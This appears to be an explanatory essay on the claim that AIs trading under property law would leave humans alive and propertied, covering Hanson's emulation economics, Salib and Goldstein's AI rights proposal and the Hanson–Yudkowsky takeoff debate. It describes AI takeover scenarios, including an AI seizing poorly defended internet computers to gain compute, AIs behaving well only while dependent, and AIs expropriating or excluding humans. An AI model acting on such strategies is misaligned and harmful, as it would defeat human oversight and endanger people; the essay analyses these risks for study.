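# The view that a law-abiding AI economy would protect humans: its development and its critics

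## What the view claims and the terms needed to follow the dispute

The law-abiding AI economy view is the claim that advanced AIs would leave humans alive and in possession of their property even if the AIs' own goals had little to do with human ones. Its defenders argue that AIs that trade, own things and rely on courts would have a self-interested reason to keep property law working, and that the same law would protect humans. The view has no settled name, and this label covers several related arguments. The economist Robin Hanson, the AI forecaster Matthew Barnett, the legal scholar Peter Salib writing with the philosopher Simon Goldstein, and the writer Guive Assadi have all defended versions of it. Alignment pessimists reject it because they expect advanced AIs to have goals that conflict with human survival or human control, and they doubt that law or trade would restrain such AIs.

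The dispute is about unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals are not the ones its makers, or humans in general, would want it to have. An unaligned AI need not wish anyone harm. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine one that cares only about discovering prime numbers. The stock example is a machine that wants as many paperclips as possible. Guive Assadi (2026), in *The case for AI property rights*, points out that such a machine could take a job, invest its wages and buy paperclips. If it were strong enough, it could also kill everyone and turn the world into paperclips. The view's defenders think the machine's circumstances would determine which it did, and that humans can influence those circumstances.

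### The chain of premises

Stripped down, the argument runs:

1. Many AIs of differing ability enter the economy over a period of years.
2. They come to hold assets, or to depend on contracts for what they want.
3. To AIs in that position, secure property is worth more than what they could seize from humans.
4. Human owners therefore keep what they have and can live on it, even once their labour is worthless.

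The forecast that many AIs will arrive over time is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years to decades. A slow takeoff would give AIs time to acquire customers, debts and savings within human institutions. A fast one could end with a single dominant AI, meaning one AI, or a group of AIs acting as one, with no rival able to check it. Assadi accepts that an AI that could kill everyone unaided and rebuild industry in days would have no practical reason to respect anyone's property.

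Counting AIs is hard because one program can run as a million copies. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by the pessimists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, treats any amount of machinery as one AI if it "does not seriously compete with itself as it grows". By that test, a million copies with one aim are one AI, so their number does not support the view that a law-abiding AI economy would protect humans.

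The prediction that AIs will own property is as much about law as about technology. Today AI companies own their AIs. Salib and Goldstein observe that an AI cannot make an enforceable contract and that its owner may take whatever it earns. They argue that the law should give AIs private-law rights, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm, which corporations already have. According to *Superintelligence and Law*, AI agents will use contracts and courts to cooperate and compete, and so become "consumers of law". But an agent can sign contracts on its owner's behalf while having nothing of its own to lose, so AIs' use of the law is not enough to support the argument that a law-abiding AI economy would protect humans.

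Expropriation means taking property from its owners without their consent and without fair payment. It need not be violent or even illegal. Salib and Goldstein consider that a future human government might tax AIs so heavily that their property rights meant nothing, and a government that answered to AIs could do the same to humans. The argument depends mainly on the premise that AIs would gain less from expropriation than from secure property, which defenders support in different ways. Salib and Goldstein stress that fighting destroys wealth and ends trade. Assadi relies on the idea of a focal point, an arrangement people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it, as two friends who lose each other at a station might both head for the clock. He thinks that existing property law is a focal point, and that AIs who robbed humans would put their own holdings in doubt.

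A rentier is someone who lives on income from property and not on wages. If AIs come to do every job better and more cheaply, humans will have to live as rentiers, on the charity of rentiers, or on public funds. Defenders of the view disagree about whether the law would still protect humans in that case. Assadi holds that robbing humans would weaken property rights even when human labour is completely obsolete, and Hanson had already compared that situation, in a 2009 essay, to choosing a country to retire in. Salib and Goldstein claim less. On their account, AIs might trade with humans for resources alone, but only until the AIs had acquired those resources. After that, private-law rights protect humans for as long as human labour is still worth buying.

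The pessimists also assume that AIs will be self-interested, but they reach the opposite conclusion. One AI might get far enough ahead to control everything, or several AIs of comparable power might reach an agreement by inspecting each other's minds or by jointly building a successor they all trust. Those AIs might well have property and law among themselves. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for that law to cover humans, who could not take part in such bargains or resist much. If an AI took a human's land, other AIs would no more consider it theft than people do when a farmer takes a hen's eggs. Humans would then lose their property, and probably their lives, while the AIs kept honouring their contracts with each other.

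The main objections bear on different parts of the chain:

- A fast takeoff, or a merger of rival AIs into one, would falsify the prediction that there will be many AIs.
- AIs that remain company property, or that hold assets only under rules of their own, would have no stake in the law that protects humans. This goes against the premise about assets and contracts.
- AIs that can tell robbing a human from robbing an AI could do the former and still trust each other. If so, secure property for AIs does not require secure property for humans, and the comparison between security and seizure comes out the other way.
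- Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence by small steps, as AIs replace people in the economy, culture and the state, without any single act of takeover. It threatens the conclusion even if nobody steals anything, because taxes, rules and prices could shift until what humans own no longer supports them.

### Comparative advantage and its limits

Some versions of the view rely on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. The principle goes back to the economist David Ricardo. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates the principle with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hotdogs and 30 buns, mainly to attack what people infer from it.

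| | Hours to make 10 hotdogs | Hours to make 15 buns | Total hours without trade | Total hours with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 | 4 | 26 | 25 |
| Sylvania | 10 | 10 | 50 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both goods faster, but it gives up 2.25 buns for every hotdog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. Suppose Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hotdogs, Sylvania makes 45 hotdogs, and they trade 30 buns for 15 hotdogs. The exchange rate of two buns per hotdog lies between what the two countries give up to make one. Each country still has its 30 buns and 30 hotdogs, but Freedonia has saved one hour of work and Sylvania five.

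Salib and Goldstein apply the same reasoning to AI. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in billing, so she pays a slower accountant $300. Likewise, their prime-hunting AI might hire humans to look after its servers, because steering repair robots would take time away from finding primes.

Yudkowsky accepts the arithmetic but denies that it protects anybody. One gap is that theft can gain more than trade. Trade saves Freedonia one hour, while seizing Sylvania's hotdogs and buns would save it all 26, minus whatever it lost in the fight. The principle doesn't determine how large that loss would be. A robber who ruined Sylvania would give up later trade, so a patient trader would catch up after 26 rounds. But a conqueror who could put the Sylvanians to work, or farm their land himself, would give up very little.

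*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024), a response to Yudkowsky's piece, points out that Ricardo's model compares trading with being left alone, which makes sense only if each side owns itself and is free to refuse. If a dictator of England had conquered Portugal, the other country in Ricardo's original example, he would still divide the making of wine and cloth efficiently between the two, but whether the Portuguese lived well would depend on his preferences. The post also corrects Yudkowsky's claim that Ricardo's law does not imply a selfish gain for Europeans from peaceful trade with Native Americans who keep their land. The model does imply that gain, but it does not show whether taking the land would have gained them more. Comparative advantage therefore assumes the secure property that the view's defenders need to establish, so they cannot derive their central premise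 from it.

The other gap concerns wages. Sylvanians are protected from falling below a certain standard of living because they can always make things for themselves, but they need land to do so. A Sylvanian without land can produce one hotdog per hour of work, and Freedonia will never pay more than 2.25 buns for it, because above that price it does better to make its own. If the worker needs three buns per hour worked to stay alive, the worker will starve at any wage Freedonia would offer, even though there are gains from trade. Yudkowsky compares this to the situation of horses after the car arrived, when it was not always profitable to give them enough hay to live on. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the point to AI. The commenter argues that if AIs are perfect substitutes for humans and cost less to run, human comparative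 advantage exists "only in theory", because the inputs that sustain a human would produce more if they were used for AI labour.

Salib and Goldstein largely concede this, and say that the outcome depends on what AIs run short of. An AI short of computer chips, which people do not need to live, could pay them in food, energy or vaccine formulas to do jobs that would otherwise tie up its processors. This would hold however intelligent the AI became. If the AI were short of energy, which humans also need, Salib and Goldstein write that its incentive would be to "seize global power production for itself and let humans starve in the dark". The favourable case is demanding, because chips need electricity to run and factories to make them, so a shortage of chips may turn into a shortage of things humans also need.

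Assadi's version does not depend on any of this, because it does not require AIs to want human labour. Showing that comparative advantage fails to protect humans therefore damages Salib and Goldstein's argument but not his.

### Law-following AI and AI welfare

Law-following AI is a goal for designers, which distinguishes it from the view described here, although the two sound alike and some of the same people work on both. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposes that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all government, should refuse to break the law even when their users tell them to. The law would impose duties on these agents without giving them rights or making them legal persons. The paper contrasts them with "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to a user and obey the law only when the risks and consequences of breaking it outweigh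 the benefits, much as a drug smuggler obeys traffic laws to avoid being stopped.

In the law-abiding AI economy view, AIs obey the law only as long as it benefits them. They share this attitude with henchmen, except that they work for themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues want AIs that would obey the law regardless, and they class their proposal as a form of alignment. The proposal works only if developers manage to instil that motive, while the economic argument is supposed to hold where developers have failed.

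Salib and Goldstein doubt that legal duties backed by penalties would restrain an unaligned AI, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a fine or a sentence. Their argument counts against punishment as a deterrent but does not apply to an AI built to obey the law. The two programmes are compatible, and Salib contributed to the *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), by O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues.

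People also confuse the view with the claim that AIs deserve rights for their own sake, because they may be conscious or able to suffer. Salib and Goldstein set that question aside, since their argument requires only that AIs respond to incentives. They also argue that the protections welfare advocates tend to favour, such as a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, would not reliably keep the peace. In their model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If both attack, each side gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing.

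In this model, a right against deletion moves some value from humans to AIs that humans still put to work. The AIs must get more than 1,000, or they would do better to revolt. Humans must keep more than 3,000, or they would do better to leave the AIs alone, and AIs left alone would attack. A one-sided attack is worth 5,000 in total, which allows such a split, for instance 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. If it were worth only 3,999, no split would satisfy both conditions. Humans would also be tempted to withdraw the protection later, since every improvement for the AIs leaves humans with less, whereas a contract leaves both sides better off.

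Salib and Goldstein would withhold some rights for the same reasons they would grant others. They would deny AIs a right to reproduce, a right to improve themselves and any comprehensive right to privacy, because AIs could use these to gain power quickly or secretly. An advocate who thought AIs were owed rights as moral beings would find it much harder to justify denying these rights, and Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that AI welfare might one day be a reason to grant them.

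## Robin Hanson's forecasts of an economy run by brain emulations, 1994 to 2008

In this dispute, the idea that humans could lose every job to machines and still live well on their property goes back to Robin Hanson. He came to economics after nine years of AI research, and in his first year of graduate school he applied textbook economics to brain emulations in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), an article in the magazine *Extropy*.

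The machines in Hanson's forecasts were emulations, computer models of particular human brains that would think and work as those people would. Hanson called them uploads in 1994 and "ems" in his later book *The Age of Em*. He supposed that designing intelligence from scratch might prove so hard that engineers would copy it first. They would scan a brain, model each small part well enough, and run the model on a computer, much as a programmer can move old software to a new machine without understanding how it works. An emulation would therefore start with a person's habits and attachments, which an unaligned AI might lack entirely.

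### Why copying would push wages down

In Hanson's example, somebody offers to finance a copy of a contract lawyer who has become an emulation. The copy would start life owing the price of its computer and body, but unlike a child it could go to work at once and repay the loan from its wages. The lawyer will agree if she thinks the copy would find life worth living after the repayments. As long as contract law pays more than the wage needed for that, she has reason to agree to more copies and lenders have reason to finance them. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls until it is near the lowest that at least one capable emulation will accept.

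Most emulated lawyers might refuse to live like that, but this would not keep wages up. A few willing ones could fill the profession with their copies, provided there were too many of these originals to form a cartel. Human lawyers and the emulations that refused would lose their work. Hanson expected jobs that need a body to last longer, so janitors would be safer than programmers.

He also expected the minimum itself to drop. Copying favours people who value life even when it is hard, and lenders would seek them out as the best credit risks. After many rounds of copying, most emulations would have values that led them to maximise the long-run return to their own line of copies, and they would give up any comfort that did not pay for itself. By 2008 Hanson had a rough list of what their pay would cover, which was too little for any human to live on: a tiny body, a few cubic centimetres of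 space to keep it in, some spare parts, a few watts of power and a network connection.

James Hughes, a bioethicist, thought governments should prevent this outcome with minimum wages and limits on copying. In a 2006 debate with Hughes about the 1994 article, Hanson gave the example of an emulated businessman who needs 10,000 workers, when an emulation costs $1 a year to run and the legal minimum wage is $100 a year. Obeying the law would cost him $1 million a year. Secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus the expense of hiding the computers, and the copies would be unlikely to report him. Hanson concluded that a government might have to inspect every computer that could run emulations efficiently, and that no country could be allowed to opt out. Hughes accepted the need for global governance but thought better surveillance technology would make enforcement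 affordable.

### The growth model

Cheap workers would also make the economy grow faster. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper he first circulated in 1998 and revised in 2001, put this into equations that cover emulations and designed AIs alike. The main one is:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ, where L = H + U

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is every other kind of capital, including education. H is human labour, and U is labour by machines intelligent enough to replace people. The exponents set how strongly each input affects output.

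Hanson treated ordinary computers as complements to human labour, meaning that more computers make an hour of work more valuable. He treated intelligent machines as substitutes, because each one adds to the supply of labour just as another worker would. This let him explain why machines had mostly raised wages so far and still predict that they would eventually lower them.

In Hanson's forecast, nobody builds intelligent machines at first because they cost too much, and wages rise with output per person. Once computers are cheap enough, investors build machine workers until a machine worker earns no more than an ordinary computer of the same price. From that point the wage follows the price of computers. If this price halved every two years, as Hanson supposed, a wage of $48,000 would fall to $1,500 within ten years.

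The model's steady growth rate is the sum of three terms, divided by 1 − β − the computer share of production. The terms are the rate of technical progress, population growth times the human share of production, and the rate at which computer prices fall times the computer share. Hanson uses 1% a year for technical progress, 1.5% a year for population growth and 0.5 for β. A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year.

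| | Before machine workers | With machine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour's share | 0.25 | 0 |
| Computers' share | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Calculation | (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ 0.48 | (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ 0.23 |
| Growth per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Output doubles every | 16 years | 18 months |

The jump comes from labour, which accounts for a quarter of production. Before the change, labour grows only as fast as the human population, but afterwards investors can buy as much of it as they want at a falling price. The result is sensitive to how fast that price falls. If computers got cheaper by only 10% a year, the same formula would give growth of about 16%.

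In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs one type at a time, starting where the human advantage is smallest. If jobs are ranked by human advantage, and the advantage is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as it is one quarter of the way up, machines could still go from 25% to 75% of job types in four years. That calculation also requires output per person to grow by 22% a year. Hanson considered his estimates conservative because he did not let faster growth speed up technical progress. But his model also assumes that new capital is ready as soon as someone pays for it and never wears out, so the changeover would be slower with real factories.

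Human wages need not collapse if rich people insist on human waiters or musicians. Hanson calculated that if such services kept a 5% share of production, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and human wages would rise with output. Without that demand for human service, people would have to get their income from capital.

### Foraging, farming, industry and the next era

Hanson argued that earlier jumps in the growth rate would have looked as absurd to people living before them as 45% a year looks beside anything on record. In *Economics Of The Singularity*, his June 2008 article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, he divided human history into eras in which output, or population in the earliest era, doubled at a roughly steady pace.

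| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |
| Next era, if the pattern holds | a week to a month | 60 to 250 times |

The range in the last row is shorter than the other rows imply. Dividing 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing by 250 gives about three weeks. The shorter range probably comes from the paper behind the article, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), where Hanson estimated that industry's underlying doubling time is 6.3 years and that the world is still moving towards it. Applied to 6.3 years, the same speed-ups give about one to five and a half weeks.

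Only something that affected the whole economy could cause such a jump, and Hanson proposed a substitute for human labour, since wages make up about two thirds of income in rich countries. The 2008 article gives three reasons to expect machine workers to speed up growth: factories can produce them much faster than parents and schools can produce human workers, the cost of computing, and so of these workers, falls faster than the economy grows, and computers improve faster the more people use them. If the change were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from trend, and two years after that it might have grown a million-fold.

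The historical record gives this projection little support, because it contains only two well-documented jumps. Hanson was the first to model economic output over such a long span, according to an analysis published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He relied mainly on figures from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population estimates. Hanson tried two kinds of curve, which fitted the data almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7% and 1.8%. The first, which he preferred, implied that output would next double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The second implied a doubling time of anywhere from about two and a half weeks to four years.

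Holden Karnofsky's *a note on historical economic growth* points out that continuous acceleration, rather than a series of distinct eras, could also have produced the record. Hanson found, however, that the simplest curve of continuous acceleration fitted much worse, with an average error of 10%, and implied infinite output in 2004.

Hanson acknowledged that his dates were weaker than his growth rates. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, it still gave an industrial doubling time of about six years, but it put the arrival of the industrial era around 2060 instead of 2020. The growth paper cites a median prediction that the next era would begin around 2025, but world output was not doubling every year or two by then. The 2008 article suggests 2075 if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared.

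### What a human investor would earn

In the 2008 article, Hanson expects the wealth of people who own land, or firms that build or run the machines, to grow "about as fast as the economy grows". Suppose the economy doubles every month, the slow end of his range, and somebody puts $10,000 into a fund that keeps pace. After a year the money has doubled 12 times, and the fund holds about $41 million. Someone who has only wages to live on, and whose work nobody will now pay for, has no income.

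Few people could go a year without spending any of the money if it were all they had. Suppose prices hold steady and each investor spends $2,000 on living costs at the end of each month. The investor with $10,000 still ends the year with about $33 million. One who starts with $1,500 has $1,000 after one month and nothing after two. A small difference in initial savings therefore determines who becomes rich and who becomes destitute, and the sum needed depends on how fast the economy grows. At the growth paper's pace of one doubling every 18 months, $10,000 would earn less than $6,000 in its first year, which few people in a rich country could live on.

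Suppose human investors earn less than the growth rate, so that their money doubles every two months while the economy doubles every month. After a year, an untouched $10,000 investment has grown to $640,000, but its share of the economy has fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was. The smaller share hardly matters for buying food and clothes if their prices haven't changed. It does matter for land, because emulations want it too. If rent starts at $1,000 a month and rises with the economy, it reaches about $4.1 million a month by the end of the year. The original $10,000 would have paid for ten months at the starting rent, but the $640,000 now pays for less than five days. An investor who had kept pace with the economy could still afford ten months.

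In 1994 Hanson advised humans who chose not to be copied to get used to the idea that their descendants would be "a rich but marginalized lineage" with a shrinking share of all wealth. High interest rates would help them. A year would feel like centuries to an emulation running hundreds of times faster than a human brain, so borrowers would have to offer it very high annual interest to wait for its money, and humans who lent or saved could earn that interest too. But competition would also favour emulations that spent nothing on pleasure and reinvested the money instead, while humans would presumably want to enjoy some of theirs.

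Martin Ford, who ran a software company, doubted that investments would gain value. He argued in *The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) that workers are also customers, so firms that saw wages collapsing would expect poor sales and stop investing. He thought share prices could rise only if investors expected other investors to spend their gains from rising share prices, which he considered circular. A sudden and unexpected loss of jobs might well cause such a slump. The objection applies less well to the long run, because income that no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who can spend it on luxuries or more machines. Emulations would also be customers, mainly for computers and energy.

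A more serious difficulty is that many people own almost nothing. In 1994 Hanson promised the ordinary person, "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer", but only if most people held a spread of assets, including shares in firms that lent to emulations, and a large part of the emulations' wages went towards repaying those loans. He suggested that people might sell fractions of their future wages in exchange for shares in mutual funds, but admitted that many might not bother and would later ask politicians to rescue them. In the 2006 debate, Hughes asked whether Hanson had in mind giving fund shares to everyone, in rich and poor countries alike. Hanson replied that his scenario was compatible with either high or low concentration of ownership, which left open how many humans would receive the gains he forecast for owners.

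### Whether the owners would keep their property

All these sums depend on nobody taking the fund away, which the growth paper assumes. Hanson writes there that human income can rise quickly "if humans retain a constant fraction of capital", and the model contains no theft, taxation or default that could cause them to lose it. The model also requires machine workers either to belong to their investors or to pay their debts, because otherwise nobody would finance them. Since the model assumes that property is secure, it cannot be used as evidence that property would be secure.

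Hanson's 2008 article in *IEEE Spectrum* mostly argues that robots would not kill humans, rather than that they would respect human property. He writes that robots "well-integrated into our economy would be unlikely to exterminate us", just as short people do not plot to murder tall ones. But emulations could still cancel their debts or tax human landlords out of their holdings without killing anyone. Hanson assumes that the owners would keep their new wealth, and writes that "Any small part of this wealth should allow humans to live comfortably somewhere". Most humans would have to live outside the emulations' own cities, where he expects rents they could not pay.

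Only the 1994 article discusses expropriation directly. Hanson asks what would happen if emulations refused to repay their loans and seized other capital by force, and he compares this to short people killing all the tall people. He argues that such revolts are rare partly because people fear the precedent. Blond people might be next, and "who knows where it would all end?" Short people also live among tall people, trade with them and have tall friends. He adds that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and that slaves and other sharply segregated classes have rebelled. He therefore concludes that emulations would probably leave human property alone if humans let them live, work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He warns against banishing them, taxing them especially heavily or treating them as property.

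The rest of his forecast makes that condition hard to meet. In his 1994 sketch, emulations might run about 260 times faster than people and have bodies 7 millimetres tall, with billions of them in a single building. They would find it cheaper to deal with others running at their own speed. Most would be very poor and many would be in debt, with idle humans among their creditors. That is much closer to the segregated classes he calls dangerous than to short people with tall friends. By 2008 he also said that his economic conclusions hold whether emulations are free or enslaved. That may be true of wages, but by his 1994 reasoning, enslaving emulations would make a revolt more likely.

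As a safety net, Hanson proposed that if many humans lost out, politicians should tax emulations and copying and give those humans the proceeds, but he also warned that a heavy tax of this kind might provoke emulations. In the 2006 debate he called such a tax a transfer from the poor to the rich. If emulations could vote, they would vastly outnumber human voters and could legally transfer money from humans to themselves. In the 1994 article, Hanson mentions that "one man, one vote" might need changing once people can copy themselves, but he does not discuss what an electorate of poor emulations would do to rich humans.

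Other parts of the forecast favour the owners. Lenders could refuse credit to every copy of an emulation if one copy had deliberately defaulted, which would give the copies a reason to keep each other honest. Investors would choose whom to copy, and Hanson thought they might choose docile people. Emulations would also compete with each other, so those that had lent money or bought land would be at risk from a general attack on property. Assadi later used similar reasoning about AIs.

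How much of this argument applies to unaligned AI depends on which of the two reasons would restrain the emulations. Friendship and a shared way of life might restrain them because they are copies of people. Fear of the precedent requires only that the robbers have something to lose and cannot be sure that robbery would stop with their first victims. Hanson wrote in a footnote that "A similar argument applies to A.I.s capable of wanting to revolt", but he did not say which part of the argument he meant.

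## The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky and how its forecasts have fared

Hanson forecast that machines would join an economy of many firms, lenders and landowners, and that growth would spread through all of it. In November and December 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they then shared. He thought a single project's AI could improve itself and outpace the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate from June 2011. "Foom" was their word for an AI's sudden rise from modest ability to overwhelming power.

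Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected machines to do most of the world's thinking eventually, and Hanson thought the economy might then grow far faster than it does now. But they disagreed about how local the growth would be. If it stays inside one project, the first premise of the law-abiding AI economy view fails, because there are no longer many AIs.

### Hanson's case that the gains would spread

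Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company called UberTool, which owns tools that help improve each other. It plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that computers could help a team build better tools for building tools. In 1968 Engelbart showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He was years ahead of nearly everyone in computing, but his team never became especially productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought the team's productivity was limited because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones,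 and the small ones come from a large community of users and builders.

Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens if quality depends on a few crucial design choices, or if early wins make later ones easier. It narrows if firms buy inputs from each other, follow common standards, leak information or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted the list but added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought recursivity explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not.

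Hanson drew his evidence from the great transitions of the past. Our form of life seems to have wiped out every other form, and early humans displaced rivals that could not copy them. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking over territory, and the other half from their neighbours copying them. Edinburgh gained somewhat from industrialising early, but it still needed a large economy around it. Hanson inferred that first movers gain less as information gets easier to copy. By 2013 he was calling this history a useful but weak guide, which seems right given so few cases.

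The Industrial Revolution is also a less reassuring precedent for property than for growth. European states took a great deal of land from other peoples while industrial technology was still spreading. So even if a technology eventually reaches everyone, it can come too late to protect the property of the last owners to get it.

### Yudkowsky's case that one project could pull ahead

In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky compared an AI that rewrites its own thinking with an investor who reinvests the interest on a bond. An investor who spends the interest receives the same amount each year, so the total received is y = m × t. If the interest goes back into more bonds, growth depends on what is already there:

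dy/dt = m × y, so y = e^(m × t)

Yudkowsky argued that technology already improves roughly exponentially even though the human brains doing the research do not improve. If the researchers improved with every advance, growth should be faster than exponential. He expected such a loop either to die out, because each improvement made the next one smaller, or to accelerate sharply. He argued that the steady growth at a faster rate that Hanson predicted would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.

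That argument is weaker over short periods. Yudkowsky granted that investment moves where returns are highest, and that this can keep growth close to exponential for a while. He also declined to put numbers on the path of a takeoff because he expected sudden jumps and bottlenecks that no equation would capture.

One such jump could come from hardware. Yudkowsky imagined an AI on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the improvements it had already thought of. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, which gives it ten thousand times as much computing power. Even if this makes it only ten times faster, the work takes five years instead of fifty, and every later improvement to its code runs on the larger system. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile until the same reactions become self-sustaining.

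The AI might not have to steal anything. Yudkowsky mentioned that it could rent huge amounts of computing power and pay for it by using half to run a service with almost unlimited demand. Such an AI would be an excellent customer for as long as it needed the rented machines, so the companies renting them out could infer little from its good behavior about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

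Yudkowsky expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as its makers. In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he argued that the benefits would then stay in one place. Two AIs that each see an apple for the first time will store what they learn in different forms, even if they run the same code. If their designs also differ, neither can easily use the other's concepts or program changes. An AI can apply an improvement to itself at once, but selling it to a differently built AI takes a lot of translation. AIs able to do that translation could already do AI theory, so he thought the takeoff would have started by then.

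Yudkowsky's timescales for takeoff varied. He once reasoned that if an AI took off at all, it would probably do so in fewer than 10^15 sequential operations or more than 10^19, because the range between was too narrow to be a likely outcome. At two billion operations a second, that means less than about six days or more than about 158 years. He called this version of the argument naive, and it leaves out chip deliveries, experiments and managers' decisions, which take weeks or months. In another exchange, Hanson said that if a takeoff lasted two years and the AI was visible after one, the world would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". So one project could end up in control even if the takeoff was too slow to count as fast by the usual definition, provided nobody else found out how the AI worked.

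### The live debate of June 2011

In a debate at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, Yudkowsky argued that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did, and Hanson argued that they would not. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it, with 20 fewer people taking a side. Hanson thought the result was probably not very informative.

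Much of the evening's debate was about whether minds are powerful because of their design or because of what they contain. Yudkowsky pointed out that about thirty thousand genes specify the whole human body, so the brain's design cannot be enormously complicated. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans, but none has been raised to be a scientist. He guessed that building a mind would take perhaps ten more insights on the scale of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality.

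Hanson compared a mind to New York. Someone could build a city with better roads and pipes in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mostly for the many things its residents already do. He thought humans overtook chimpanzees because language let them accumulate culture, and that this did not require a series of brilliant changes to the brain. He also cited Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify itself. When it stopped making progress, Lenat concluded that it had known too little, and he spent years building a large store of knowledge into another program, Cyc. Yudkowsky answered that Cyc had not taken off either, which was some evidence against Lenat's conclusion.

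The number of insights needed affects how far one team can get ahead. In Hanson's example, one team has thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals have thirty that it lacks. Insights leak in both directions and the overall lead stays small. If only one insight matters, one team may have it while everybody else has nothing. Hanson pointed out that software firms move to Silicon Valley knowing that their secrets will leak, because they also benefit from other firms' leaks. Yudkowsky replied that organisations can keep their secrets if they are willing to accept what secrecy requires, and gave the US National Security Agency as an example.

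A small lead need not win the whole market. Yudkowsky cited an analysis by Carl Shulman, who wrote guest posts in the 2008 debate, suggesting that a firm whose emulations ran 10% faster would soon supply everyone. But Yudkowsky also recalled a study that found fivefold differences in productivity between factories, with the worst taking ten years to go out of business. He conceded that in practice the faster firm need not take the whole market, though "only because the market is inefficient". Faster and better informed AI buyers might remove some of that inefficiency.

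Hanson also conceded that if computing were already cheap when a team finished the first emulation, that team could run a great many copies before anyone else had any. He thought this unlikely because he expected computing still to be expensive at that point. But an emulation does not work at all until it is fully right, and then it works as well as the person it copies. The technology he had been forecasting since 1994 could therefore produce a sudden local advantage more easily than software that improves in small steps.

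### What the number of AIs means for property

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become dominant. Such an AI could make whatever it wanted more cheaply than it could buy it, so it would not need trading partners. A thief normally loses the trust of lenders and customers, but this AI would not depend on either, and no court could enforce a judgment against it. Humans would keep their homes and savings only if the AI wanted them to, which is why Yudkowsky so strongly emphasized choosing its goals correctly.

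In *Not Taking Over the World*, Yudkowsky asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. Yudkowsky ruled out the answer that the AI would pursue its own interests as a trading partner of humanity, because its maker could have built something else and would be responsible for that choice. Hanson replied that he would take advice, think very carefully and make no sudden moves. He objected that the situation was unlikely and drew attention away from more probable ones, but he did not suggest that existing law would bind whoever held the power.

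Law has a larger role if there are many AIs. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson noted that economists routinely model people as selfish and think they understand how selfish agents cooperate. He thought selfish AIs might have to spend somewhat more on policing, but a global economy could survive. AIs might even show each other parts of their minds to prove that they meant to keep a promise. Yudkowsky agreed that AIs would resemble economists' imaginary agents more closely than humans do, and this worried him. He feared that a population of AIs would find it easy to "cut the legacy humans out of their legal systems".

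Yudkowsky also doubted that humans would have much to sell in such an economy. He argued that AIs could improve one another but not a biological brain, which made humanity like "a country that no one can invest in". A mind thinking a million times faster than a person would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. He did not expect it to spend a year of its own time explaining a problem to somebody who would reply slowly and probably get the answer wrong. If humans had little to sell, they would have to live on what they owned.

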